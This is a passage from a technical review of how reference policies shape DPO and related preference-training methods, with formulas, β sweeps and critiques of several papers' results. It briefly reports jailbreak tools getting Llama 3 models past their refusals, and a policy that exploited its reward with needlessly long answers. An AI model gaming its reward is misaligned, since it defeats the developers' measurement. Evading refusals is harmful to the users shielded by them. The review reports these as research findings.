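$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) \;\le\; -\log\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This follows from setting the policy margin to zero. For example, a pair might have a reference margin of −47, which is one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy margin must rise by 47 to reach zero, whatever the value of β. This requires the loss to fall from 0.69 to 0.009 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.49 at β = 0.01. When the margin reaches zero, the pair's weight is 0.009 at β = 0.1 and 0.38 at β = 0.01.

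Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to correcting rankings. The sweep by Liu and colleagues suggests that this depends partly on β. Mistral's reference ranked 56.5% of the validation pairs wrongly. At β = 0.1, the net improvement equals about 11% of those pairs, close to the result for Pythia, but at β = 0.005 it equals about 48%. Lowering β can make DPO reverse the reference's rankings much more often, but the generated text degenerates at about the same value of β.

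Finished models rank pairs poorly as well. Chen and colleagues tested four public chat models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records the share of raters who preferred each response. The models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after a correction for length. Chen and colleagues also used the reference probabilities and the raters' shares to calculate the accuracy a perfectly trained policy would have. This accuracy depends on β, and the median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99% without the length correction.

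That gap probably overstates the failure of training. The calculation assumes that the policy learned the AlpacaFarm preferences exactly, but the four models had been trained on other preference data. It also treats a unanimous panel's preference as almost certain, although a small panel can agree by chance. The Pythia result is better evidence because it uses the same pairs the model was trained on.

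A correct ranking is not the same as good writing, either. Chen and colleagues trained a series of Pythia models in which they multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a factor γ, from 0 (no reference) to 2 (double the usual influence):

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\gamma\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with a win rate, for which GPT-4 judged 500 of the model's own answers. The two measures rose together while the policy was close to the reference. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The same thing happened during an ordinary DPO run, even though the loss on test pairs was still falling. They speculate that widening the margins eventually damages the writing ability a model gained in pretraining. Mistral's results fit this explanation, since its ranking accuracy at β = 0.005 was the best in the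 sweep but its score was lower than at β = 0.1.

For the French and English prompt, a policy might learn to rank the two posts correctly and still answer badly, because the two posts are only a tiny part of what it could write. A policy that has not reversed a wrong ranking is still more likely to write the wrong post than the right one. Neither study measured either outcome on conflicting prompts.

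### Whether DPO needs the reference

A weaker pull helps up to a point, and Liu and colleagues tested removing the reference altogether by training Mistral on the DPO loss without the reference margin. They prove that the new loss corresponds to an objective that rewards varied responses instead of closeness to a reference. In effect, it replaces the reference with one that gives every possible response the same probability. The best run without the margin scored 12.84, and its answers were on average twice as long as those from the best DPO run.

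They also tried using the same fine-tuned model as a reference that scored each response without seeing the prompt. Its reference margin between two given responses is therefore the same for every prompt, including conflicting ones. In the running example, it would pull equally hard toward the French post whether the system message demanded French or English. This variant scored 13.63 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 for standard DPO, so showing the reference the prompt may help on general instructions. It could still hurt on prompts where the reference favours the wrong instruction, but the benchmark has no separate score for those.

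The sweep also reversed an earlier comparison between DPO and ORPO, a reference-free method that adds ordinary training on the preferred responses. ORPO had scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the 13.42 of the published Zephyr model, trained with DPO at β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, DPO scored 16.25.

This is weaker evidence for DPO than it looks. Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard instead of training that model themselves. They also chose the best of five values of β using the same benchmark on which they made the comparison, which gives DPO an advantage. The remaining difference of about 1.5 points is close to one standard error. The reversal does show that beating DPO at β = 0.1 is little evidence that a method would beat DPO at a better setting.

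### Replacing the reference with a stronger model

The reference does not have to be a copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues next kept the two starting models but used stronger chat models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40). They again trained with several values of β, and the table gives the best score for each pairing of starting model and reference.

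| Model in training | Own starting model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 20.25 (β = 1) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 (β = 0.02) | 7.85 (β = 1) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

Mistral gained four points from the stronger Mistral reference. With the same reference, Tulu 2 fell below its untrained score of 8.50, and its output degenerated when β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. They note that the two Mistral models come from the same base model, and that Tulu 2 and Llama 3 belong to related families. A shared token vocabulary does not seem necessary, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 have different ones.

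Compatibility is a reasonable guess, but it is based on four combinations, and one of the two successes is a gain of only 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues had no way to measure similarity in advance. They considered KL divergence but found it too hard to estimate reliably over whole responses. A developer would therefore have to train with a reference to find out whether it is compatible.

A simpler explanation for Mistral's gain is that the policy mostly copied the reference. When the reference is a different model, the policy and reference margins no longer start equal. At β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.99 if the policy margin is 5 below the reference margin, and 0.007 if it is 5 above. Training then works almost entirely on pairs where the reference favours the preferred response more strongly than the policy does, and nearly stops once the policy has caught up. Mistral's best score of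 20.25 is just below the reference's 20.55, and even β = 10 gave 18.74. Training Mistral directly on the stronger model's answers would have shown how much the preference labels added.

Copying is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct was by far the strongest reference and helped much less. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues used the best Mistral model from the β sweep as the reference and trained the original starting model again, equivalent to a single round of updating the reference. At β = 1 the new policy scored 16.75, slightly above the reference's 16.24, but at every other β it scored about 15.

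The best β rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1 in the combinations where a new reference helped. By the margin identity, a strong pull does less harm when the reference ranks more pairs correctly, so we would expect roughly this rise if the better models also ranked pairs more accurately. They may not, given how many pairs were still pessimistic under the preference-trained reference that Yuan and colleagues tried. Either way, a β that works well with one reference is a poor guide to the right β for another.

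### A reference that has lost rare responses

A reference policy can write well on average and still be a poor anchor if it almost never gives the response a developer wants. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) study how distillation can cause this. Developers who need a small, cheap model often distill a larger one, by training the small model on the larger model's text, and then do preference training on the small model. Distillation tends to preserve common responses and lose rare ones. Cha and Cho compare this order with doing preference training before distillation.

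Their first test used points on a plane in place of text. The true distribution had eight clusters. A broad model had six components to fit them, and a narrow model distilled from it had three or four. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Aligning the broad model before distilling it gave higher rewards in nearly every setting, over 20 random seeds and with both DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods. Longer training did not make up for distilling first. At β of 1 or more, models distilled first sometimes covered more of the true distribution by spreading probability widely, but few of their samples landed near the target.

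Cha and Cho then repeated the comparison with small language models from the SmolLM2 family. The broad model had 360 million parameters and the narrow one 135 million. A third model, also with 135 million parameters, supplied a reward based on the probability it assigned to each text. Both orders ended with a model of 135 million parameters. Aligning first again gave higher rewards, with both reinforcement learning and DPO, and its results varied less across three seeds.

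They attribute the difference to the reference, arguing that a response the reference has lost rarely appears in the training samples, and that when it does, the penalty discourages the policy from recovering it. This is plausible and agrees with the theory of coverage, but the experiment changes more than the reference. With alignment first, the model being trained is also larger and starts from a broader distribution. Isolating the reference would require training the same small model twice, once against a small reference and once against a large one. The swaps by Liu and colleagues did separate the reference from the model being trained, and a stronger reference sometimes made results worse.

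The language-model test is also far from ordinary use, since every text began from the single prompt "The" and the reward had no labelling errors. Cha and Cho acknowledge both limits and call for tests on much larger models. For a developer who wants a model to point out conflicts between instructions, the modest practical lesson is to check whether the starting model ever does this, and whether it still does after distillation, before relying on preference training to make it common.

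### A tilt that the labels do not correct

The margin identity also implies that if labels express no preference about some feature of a response, the optimal policy keeps the reference's habits for that feature. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ran into this while trying to remove bias from labels. Their method assumes that labellers favour responses with some declared attribute, such as greater length, regardless of quality. It adds a term for this bias to the DPO loss:

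$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})+b_k\,d\big)$$

Here $b_k$ is the estimated bias of labeller *k*, and *d* is 1 if only the preferred response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. When a labeller's bias can explain a choice, the policy learns less from that choice.

To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated 60 labellers, who on average favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black people. Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose a woman's name with probability 0.465. Standard DPO raised this to 0.967. With the corrected method, it was 0.49, which they note is near the reference model's own rate rather than an even 0.50.

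By itself, the corrected policy's rate of 0.49 is weak evidence that the reference's tilt survived, since it is closer to 0.50 than to the reference's 0.465. The other results are stronger evidence. Across two models and two attributes, the corrected policy ended above the reference in all four combinations, by 0.03 to 0.09. For names associated with Black people, the 8B model went from 0.521 to about 0.55, further from an even split. The correction apparently left some of the labellers' bias in place, which added to the reference's rate. The 0.49 is then probably the result of a reference slightly below one half plus a little leftover bias.

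Mathematically, a bias that all labellers share looks the same in the labels as a real difference in quality, so the labels cannot determine how often the policy should use the attribute. By default the reference determines this, but a developer can choose a target rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues demonstrated this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using the biased DPO policy as both starting point and reference. They paired its answers with copies that had a different name, and included every pair twice, once with each version preferred, so that the labels cancelled out. They then added a fixed offset to the loss to push the policy toward an even split. The probability of a woman's name fell from 0.96 to 0.50, averaged over three seeds, and that of a name associated with Black people fell from 0.99 to 0.47. They had to use a larger offset than theory prescribes, because the prescribed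 one had lowered both probabilities only to about 0.75 in a first run.

A tendency to answer in English could be treated as an attribute in the same way, but a fixed target rate would not resolve the conflict between French and English instructions, because the right rate is 100% when the system message requires English and 0% when it requires French. The correction would have to depend on the prompt, but the offset that Ferrara and colleagues tested is the same for every prompt.

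## Trials of reference policies that are updated or replaced

Standard DPO compares the policy with the same frozen reference model throughout training. A developer can also let the reference change, so that the policy is pulled toward a model that has already learned from the labels.

### Repeated rounds on the same labels

Suppose a developer trains a policy to its optimum, makes it the new reference, and trains again on the same labels. Each round adds the reward gap divided by β to the margin, by the margin identity. In the running example, the system message requires English, the reference gives the English post a probability of 0.1, and the reward gap and β are both 0.5, so each round adds 1 to the margin. The last two rows of the table show the opposite case, where the reference gives the right post a higher probability but the labels mark the wrong one as preferred.

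| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels right: margin | −2.197 | −1.197 | −0.197 | +0.803 |
| Labels right: probability of the right post | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Labels wrong: margin | +2.197 | +1.197 | +0.197 | −0.803 |
| Labels wrong: probability of the right post | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

With correct labels, the policy ranks the pair correctly after the third round, although β never changed. After *n* rounds the margin is

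$$\Delta_n = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{n\,\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)}{\beta}$$

which is also the optimum of a single round with β divided by *n*. Three rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.167.

However, the pull toward the reference no longer limits the total drift. If reward scores stay between −*R* and *R*, the bound from Song and colleagues limits the optimal policy's KL divergence from its reference to 2*R*/β. After *n* rounds, the corresponding limit on the divergence from the original reference is 2*nR*/β, which grows with each round.

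Errors in the reward accumulate in the same way. Suppose the reference is neutral between two equally good responses, and a quirk of the labels gives one of them a reward advantage of 0.05. At β = 0.5, the policy chooses that response 52% of the time after one round and 95% of the time after 30. If we treat the reference as a prior and the labels as evidence, this procedure counts the same evidence again in every round. New labels would help average out random mistakes, but would repeat any bias that the labellers share.

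In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, so replacing the reference might still have a different effect from lowering β. Each replacement resets the weight of every pair to 0.5, including pairs whose training signal had faded. A trial can show whether this helps only if its baseline is DPO with a well-chosen β.

### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced a method called TR-DPO, with two ways of updating the reference during a run. The soft update blends the policy's parameters θ into the reference's parameters after every training step:

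$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The hard update leaves the reference alone for τ steps and then copies the policy into it:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \theta \quad \text{every } \tau \text{ steps}$$

A larger α or a smaller τ makes the reference follow the policy more closely, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

Updating the reference was meant to reduce likelihood displacement, in which DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that once the gradient weights have shrunk, the loss surface is too flat for the policy to reverse the drop, and that a new reference restores the curvature. They first tested this on a tiny network with nine possible sequences and one preference pair. Over 100 random seeds, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair, while both update rules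 moved it toward the preferred sequence.

The next tests used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, trained on either Anthropic's chatbot comparisons or paired summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each TR-DPO model with answers from plain DPO. Both methods used β = 0.05, which best balanced quality and drift in a sweep on the smallest model.

Copying every 512 steps won more comparisons than it lost in five of the six combinations of model size and task, by 2 to 8 percentage points. The largest gain, 8.4 points, was for summaries with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Copying lost the sixth combination by 4 points. Blending with α = 0.6 was ahead in three combinations and behind in the other three. The standard error of each difference is about 4 points, so these results favour copying only slightly.

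That gain is hard to attribute to the new reference. A single pass over about 73,400 summary pairs with a batch size of 128 takes about 573 steps. Copying the policy into the reference every 512 steps therefore updates it only once, with about 60 steps left and the learning rate close to zero. The run is the same as plain DPO until then, so either the last steps matter a great deal or much of the difference is chance.

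The sweep of β is better evidence. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted answer quality against KL divergence from the starting model for DPO and TR-DPO on Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods did equally well close to the starting model. Further away, DPO deteriorated earlier and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. The curves should have coincided if updating the reference were only another way of lowering β.

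They also compared runs that had drifted equally far, using β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.03 for TR-DPO. Both the preferred and the rejected responses kept more of their probability under TR-DPO, which fits the likelihood displacement explanation. The main weakness is that they chose α and τ using the same quality scores, which gives TR-DPO an advantage.

The largest gains came from Llama 3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. When training started from a version that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, DPO scored 18.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the soft update with α = 0.8 and 27.7 for the hard update with τ = 32. When training started from Meta's chat version, the scores were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8, in that order.

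Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper on SimPO, a reference-free method, instead of training those models themselves. They followed that paper's setup, but their fine-tuned starting model scored 8.5, while Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), *Learning Where It Matters*, lists one that scored 6.2 alongside the same DPO result. They also chose α and τ from sweeps on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The nine-point gain is probably too large to come entirely from these differences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reference.

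The best update frequency also varied greatly. On Llama 3, scores rose as copies became more frequent, from 20.3 with τ = 256 to 27.7 with τ = 32, but training became unstable below τ = 16. This resembles the effect of lowering β, which helps until the text degenerates. On Pythia 2.8B with the chatbot comparisons, copying every 64 steps lost to DPO by 51% to 30%, while copying once or twice per run beat DPO. Possibly β was already well chosen for Pythia, so loosening the constraint further could only hurt.

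The soft update does not fit this pattern well. If the policy moves at a steady rate, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, or two-thirds of a step when α = 0.6. This reference follows the policy far more closely than one copied every 64 steps, yet training with it on Pythia 2.8B beat DPO by 10 points on the same data. Something other than how closely the reference follows the policy must therefore also matter.

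Updating the reference did not help against adversarial prompts. Gorbatovski and colleagues attacked the Llama 3 models with two automated tools that write prompts to get around a model's refusals. The best single template from one tool succeeded on 97% of forbidden questions with DPO and on 98% or 99% with the two versions of TR-DPO. The other tool succeeded every time with all three. Because the attacks almost always succeeded with plain DPO, the test could hardly show whether updating the reference made the models less robust.

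### A second run guided by the first

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the reference only between training runs. They first trained the starting model with DPO or SimPO. They then used the trained model as the frozen reference for a second run, which applied DPO to the original starting model with the same preference pairs.

The second run differs from ordinary DPO from its very first step. The weight of a pair is now

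$$w = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{guide}} - \Delta_\theta)\big)$$

where Δ_guide is the margin under the model from the first run. Suppose β = 0.1. If the first run raised a pair's margin by 20, the pair starts the second run with a weight of 0.88. If the first run lowered the margin by 10, the weight is 0.27. Ordinary DPO would start both pairs at 0.5. The second run therefore learns mostly from pairs that the first run was able to learn, and less from those that it could not.

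In theory, Pre-DPO is equivalent to two of the repeated rounds, because the optimum does not depend on where the second run starts. In the running example, both lead to a margin of −0.197. In practice, Pre-DPO returns the policy to the starting model for the second run, so it takes a different path to the optimum.

Pan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They put the base versions through supervised fine-tuning, then trained them on UltraFeedback. Meta and Alibaba had already trained the instruct versions to follow instructions. For these, a reward model ranked six answers that the instruct model itself had generated for each UltraFeedback prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores with DPO as the first-stage method.

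| Starting model | DPO score | Best β for DPO | Pre-DPO score | Best β for Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5 | 0.005 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 36.3 | 0.05 | 39.3 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 24.8 | 0.005 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 52.2 | 0.01 | 53.3 | 0.05 |

When the reference policy was a model trained with SimPO, Pre-DPO improved on SimPO by 1.2 to 5 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, scores rose for seven of the eight combinations and fell by half a point for the other.

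This is a fairer comparison than the one for TR-DPO on Llama 3. Pan and colleagues searched seven values of β and several learning rates for both the baseline and their own method. To check whether extra training explained the gains, they also ran ordinary DPO for two passes over the data. The two Llama models scored 11.0 and 35.2 with this extra training, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 with Pre-DPO.

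The best β for both base models was 0.005, the smallest value in the search, so a smaller β might have given a stronger baseline. The individual gains are also modest compared with the standard error, which is about 0.8 points for scores like these, judging by the figures in Gorbatovski and colleagues. But the gains all go in the same direction, which is less likely to be chance. Liu and colleagues found a smaller improvement of about half a point when they retrained Mistral in nearly the same way.

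The best β was higher for Pre-DPO in three of the four cases. Liu and colleagues also found that the best β rose when they replaced the reference with a better model.

Pan and colleagues also found higher average weights at the end of training under Pre-DPO, and took this as a sign that Pre-DPO uses the data better. This is weak evidence, because the weight is high when the policy margin is still below the reference margin, and a preference-trained reference tends to have larger margins to begin with.

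Giving a pair less weight is useful if the first run failed on it because the label was wrong, but if the pair was pessimistic and needed a large change, the failure becomes more likely to persist. On the French and English prompt, if the first run learned to obey the system message only when it demanded French, the resulting reference would focus the second run on those prompts. Pan and colleagues tested only general instructions, so their scores cannot be used to tell whether this happens.

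### A perturbed copy as the reference

Cho and colleagues build a new reference for every batch of training pairs, in a method called Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO). They define the margin *M* with the average log-probability per token, so that longer responses do not automatically score lower. For each batch, the method finds the small change to the policy's parameters that would reduce the average margin fastest, and makes a temporary copy with that change. It then compares each pair's margin under the policy with its margin under the copy:

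$$\Gamma = M_\theta - M_{\mathrm{copy}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Gamma - c)$$

Here *c* is a fixed target, and training treats the copy's margin as a constant. A pair whose margin collapses under the small change has a large Γ and a small weight. Cho and colleagues consider such pairs fragile and more likely to have unreliable labels.

The copy replaces the reference in the loss, but it stays the same short distance from the current policy throughout training, so nothing pulls the policy back to the starting model. Here β sets how strongly fragility affects the weights instead of the strength of the pull toward a frozen reference.

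To test the method under noisy labels, Cho and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's comparisons with some of the labels reversed. In one set of runs, they reversed labels at random. In another, they reversed labels based on response length, making shorter responses look better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed for noisy labels.

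| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

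GAPO had the highest accuracy in every column except the last for length-dependent reversals, where it tied with DPO. But it was already 3.5 points ahead of DPO with no reversed labels. Raising random reversals from none to 40% lowered the accuracy of both methods by similar amounts, 7.0 points for GAPO and 6.3 for DPO.

A test on Mistral 7B gave a similar result. With 20% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, GAPO scored 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2, Dr. DPO 27.4 and SimPO 25.1. With the original labels, GAPO scored 35.7 and SimPO 32.1, so the reversed labels lowered GAPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0.

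The weights help explain why GAPO gives so little protection. After one pass over data with 20% of labels reversed, the average weight of a reversed pair was 16.9% lower than that of a correct pair. If each pair counts in proportion to its weight, this has the same effect as reducing the share of reversed labels from 20% to about 17%. Cho and colleagues caution that the weight does not reliably detect wrong labels.

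With the original labels, GAPO scored 3.6 to 8.9 points above DPO on all four models tested. The DPO scores for Llama 3 are identical to those that Gorbatovski and colleagues took from the SimPO paper, so they probably come from that paper too. The comparison with SimPO on Mistral is stronger evidence because it used the same three random seeds for both methods. GAPO averaged 34.5 and SimPO 31.4. GAPO takes about twice as long per step, but a second pass over the data raised SimPO's average only to 33.0. These results support the reweighting, but they show little about the value of a reference, since neither method has a lasting one.

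*ADPO* (2025) compares fixed and moving references more directly, in simulations where a policy chooses among four candidates and learns from noisy preferences. With reversed labels, a reference updated to match the policy every five passes did about 6% better than a frozen one. This seems to contradict the prediction that errors accumulate when the reference moves, but the policy collected preferences as it explored, and random mistakes in new labels tend to cancel out over time. The frozen reference did slightly better when the test conditions differed from training.

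### Two references at once

Besides the KL penalty, proximal policy optimisation has a second restraint. It limits how much each update can change the current policy, by clipping the ratio between new and old probabilities. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restraints increasingly conflict as training proceeds, because the next policy has to stay near two models that are moving apart. They replace both with a single objective:

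$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[A(x,y)] - \beta\Big(\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

π₀ is the starting model and π_t the current policy. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the pull that goes to the starting model. *A* is the advantage, meaning the reward minus the current policy's average reward on that prompt. Subtracting the same average from both responses leaves their reward gap unchanged.

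He and colleagues prove that the two pulls are equivalent to one pull toward a blend of the models, proportional to π₀ raised to the power λ times π_t raised to the power 1 − λ. If each round reaches its optimum, the margin therefore changes as follows:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \lambda\,\Delta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_t + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

This reduces to the margin identity for a fixed reference when λ = 1, and to the repeated-rounds example, where the margin grows without limit, when λ = 0. For λ between 0 and 1, the margin settles at Δ₀ plus the reward gap divided by λβ. In the running example with β = 0.5, it settles at −0.197 if λ = 0.5 and at 7.8 if λ = 0.1.

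So the double pull still limits total drift, but only as strongly as a fixed reference would with β multiplied by λ. At λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values that He and colleagues used in their tests, the long-run pull equals that of a fixed reference with β = 0.005. Their practical algorithm takes single steps and rescales the advantages, so this is only a guide to its behaviour.

Their cleanest comparison added the double pull to proximal policy optimisation and changed little else. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, this raised the policy's win rate against its starting model from 80.9% to 88.4%. The policy trained with the double pull beat the one trained without it 58.5% of the time. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the responses and also supplied the training rewards in their main experiments with Qwen2-7B. If it also supplied the rewards here, both policies could have learned to exploit its errors,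 and the test would not detect this.

He and colleagues then developed a full method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). It samples responses from the current policy and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning, giving more weight to responses that have a high advantage and a relatively high probability under the starting model. They trained Qwen2-7B with DAR and with several online methods on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4 Turbo as an independent judge. DAR had the highest average win rate against the starting model, at 92.4%. GRPO, a method related to proximal policy optimisation that compares several responses to the same prompt, was second at 85.2%.

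Most of that lead came from summaries, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. The 0.3-point difference on harmlessness is within the margin of error. Some of the lead also came from supervised training. When He and colleagues optimised the same double-pull objective with ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward collapsed during training.

They also varied β for DAR and the online baselines, and plotted reward against KL divergence. DAR appears to reach higher reward at lower divergence, but its divergence is measured from the blended reference, which moves with the policy, so the same total drift looks smaller. It is fairer to compare the highest reward each method reached at any β, and by that measure DAR led on summaries and helpfulness and was about level with the baselines on harmlessness.

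The experimental results were consistent with the long-run formula as λ fell. With β held at 0.05, a smaller λ gave better results and longer answers. But at λ = 0, where only the current policy restrains the next one, the model exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response. Liu and colleagues found that this marker became less probable when β was very small. A long reinforcement-learning run that replaces its reference from time to time is an intermediate case, because the reference limits drift between replacements but nothing ties the policy to the original model over the whole run.

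Other researchers have studied training with several references. The algebra of the blend also applies to two frozen models, so the reference margin is a weighted average of their margins. Suppose one model usually answers in French and the other in English, each giving its usual language a probability of 0.9 whichever language the system message specifies. With equal weights, their margins cancel. At β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5, the optimal policy gives the post in the required language a probability of 0.73, whether that language is French or English. With the French-leaning model alone, the probability would be 0.96 when French is required and 0.23 when English is required.

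A blend of this kind is less useful for rare responses. If a response that points out a conflict between instructions has a probability of 10% under one model and one in a million under the other, its probability under the equal blend is only about 0.03%, because the blend takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities. A developer who wants that response would do better to use the first model alone.

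## Trials that drop the reference policy or use it on some pairs only

Updating or improving the reference policy still leaves it in the loss for every pair. Some developers remove it entirely, which also saves the memory and computing time a second model needs. Others ignore it only on pairs where it disagrees with the label.

### What SimPO and ORPO use instead of a reference

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score each response by its average log-probability per token under the policy. The loss on a pair is

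$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{s}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{s}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-m\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response, *s* scales the scores and *m* is a target margin. The paper writes β for *s*, but *s* does not control how close the model stays to a reference policy. The recommended values are 2 to 2.5 for *s* and 0.5 to 1.5 for *m*.

Length normalisation, which divides by |*y*|, corrects for the lower total log-probability of long responses. Without it, the policy has to raise the probability of long responses disproportionately whenever the preferred one is longer. Meng and colleagues found that a model trained without length normalisation wrote longer and worse answers.

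SimPO replaces DPO's reference margin with a fixed target margin. In DPO, a pair's weight falls to 0.5 when the policy margin reaches the reference margin, which differs from pair to pair. In SimPO with *s* = 2 and *m* = 1, the weight falls to 0.5 when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, regardless of the starting model's margin on that pair. If the two averages are equal, the weight is 0.73.

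SimPO also differs from DPO in scale. For two responses of 250 tokens each, *s* = 2.5 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 0.01. DPO has the same multiplier at β = 0.01, but many DPO models used β = 0.1. SimPO and DPO at β = 0.1 therefore differ tenfold in scale, as well as in whether they use a reference.

The SimPO loss does not keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the tendency of large models to learn without forgetting much. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed low.

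Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, use a likelihood term instead:

$$-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

*P* is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so ORPO normalises for length too. The first term is the ordinary supervised training loss on the preferred response. The second compares the odds of the two responses, and λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues added the comparison after a pilot in which training a small model only on preferred responses also made the rejected ones more probable. ORPO trains on both terms at once, so it needs no separate fine-tuning stage.

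The likelihood term dominates. If *P* is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, and λ is 0.1, the value used for Mistral, the likelihood term pushes the preferred response's log-probability up about 12 times as hard as the second term does. It pulls the policy toward the responses labelled as preferred, whereas a reference pulls it toward the starting model. If a label is wrong, the likelihood term therefore directly raises the probability of the wrong response. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that combines features of several preference methods, nonetheless describes this term as regularisation.

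Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, object that SimPO has no such term, so a policy can meet the target margin by making the preferred response less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. This problem, called likelihood displacement, can also occur with DPO. Their method adds a likelihood term and a penalty that keeps the tokens of rejected responses from becoming extremely improbable. They report better results than DPO and SimPO on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. However, they ran DPO only at β = 0.1 and SimPO apparently with a target margin of 0.2, which is below the recommended range.

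Yuan and colleagues tested a likelihood term more directly by adding it to DPO. They tried five weights for the term on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The best weight raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 26.1 and left the uncorrected win rate at 21.9.

### How the 2024 scores have held up

The early case for ORPO rested on weak baselines. Hong and colleagues reported an uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.2% for Mistral trained with ORPO and 11.0% for the published Zephyr model, with standard errors of about one point. Their own DPO runs largely failed. Phi-2 scored 0.8% after DPO, and Llama 2 produced text they could not evaluate.

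SimPO's early results were stronger. The table gives length-controlled scores from Meng and colleagues (2024) and from Yuan and colleagues, who repeated the comparison in 2026.

| Starting model | DPO, 2024 | SimPO, 2024 | DPO, 2026 | SimPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 |

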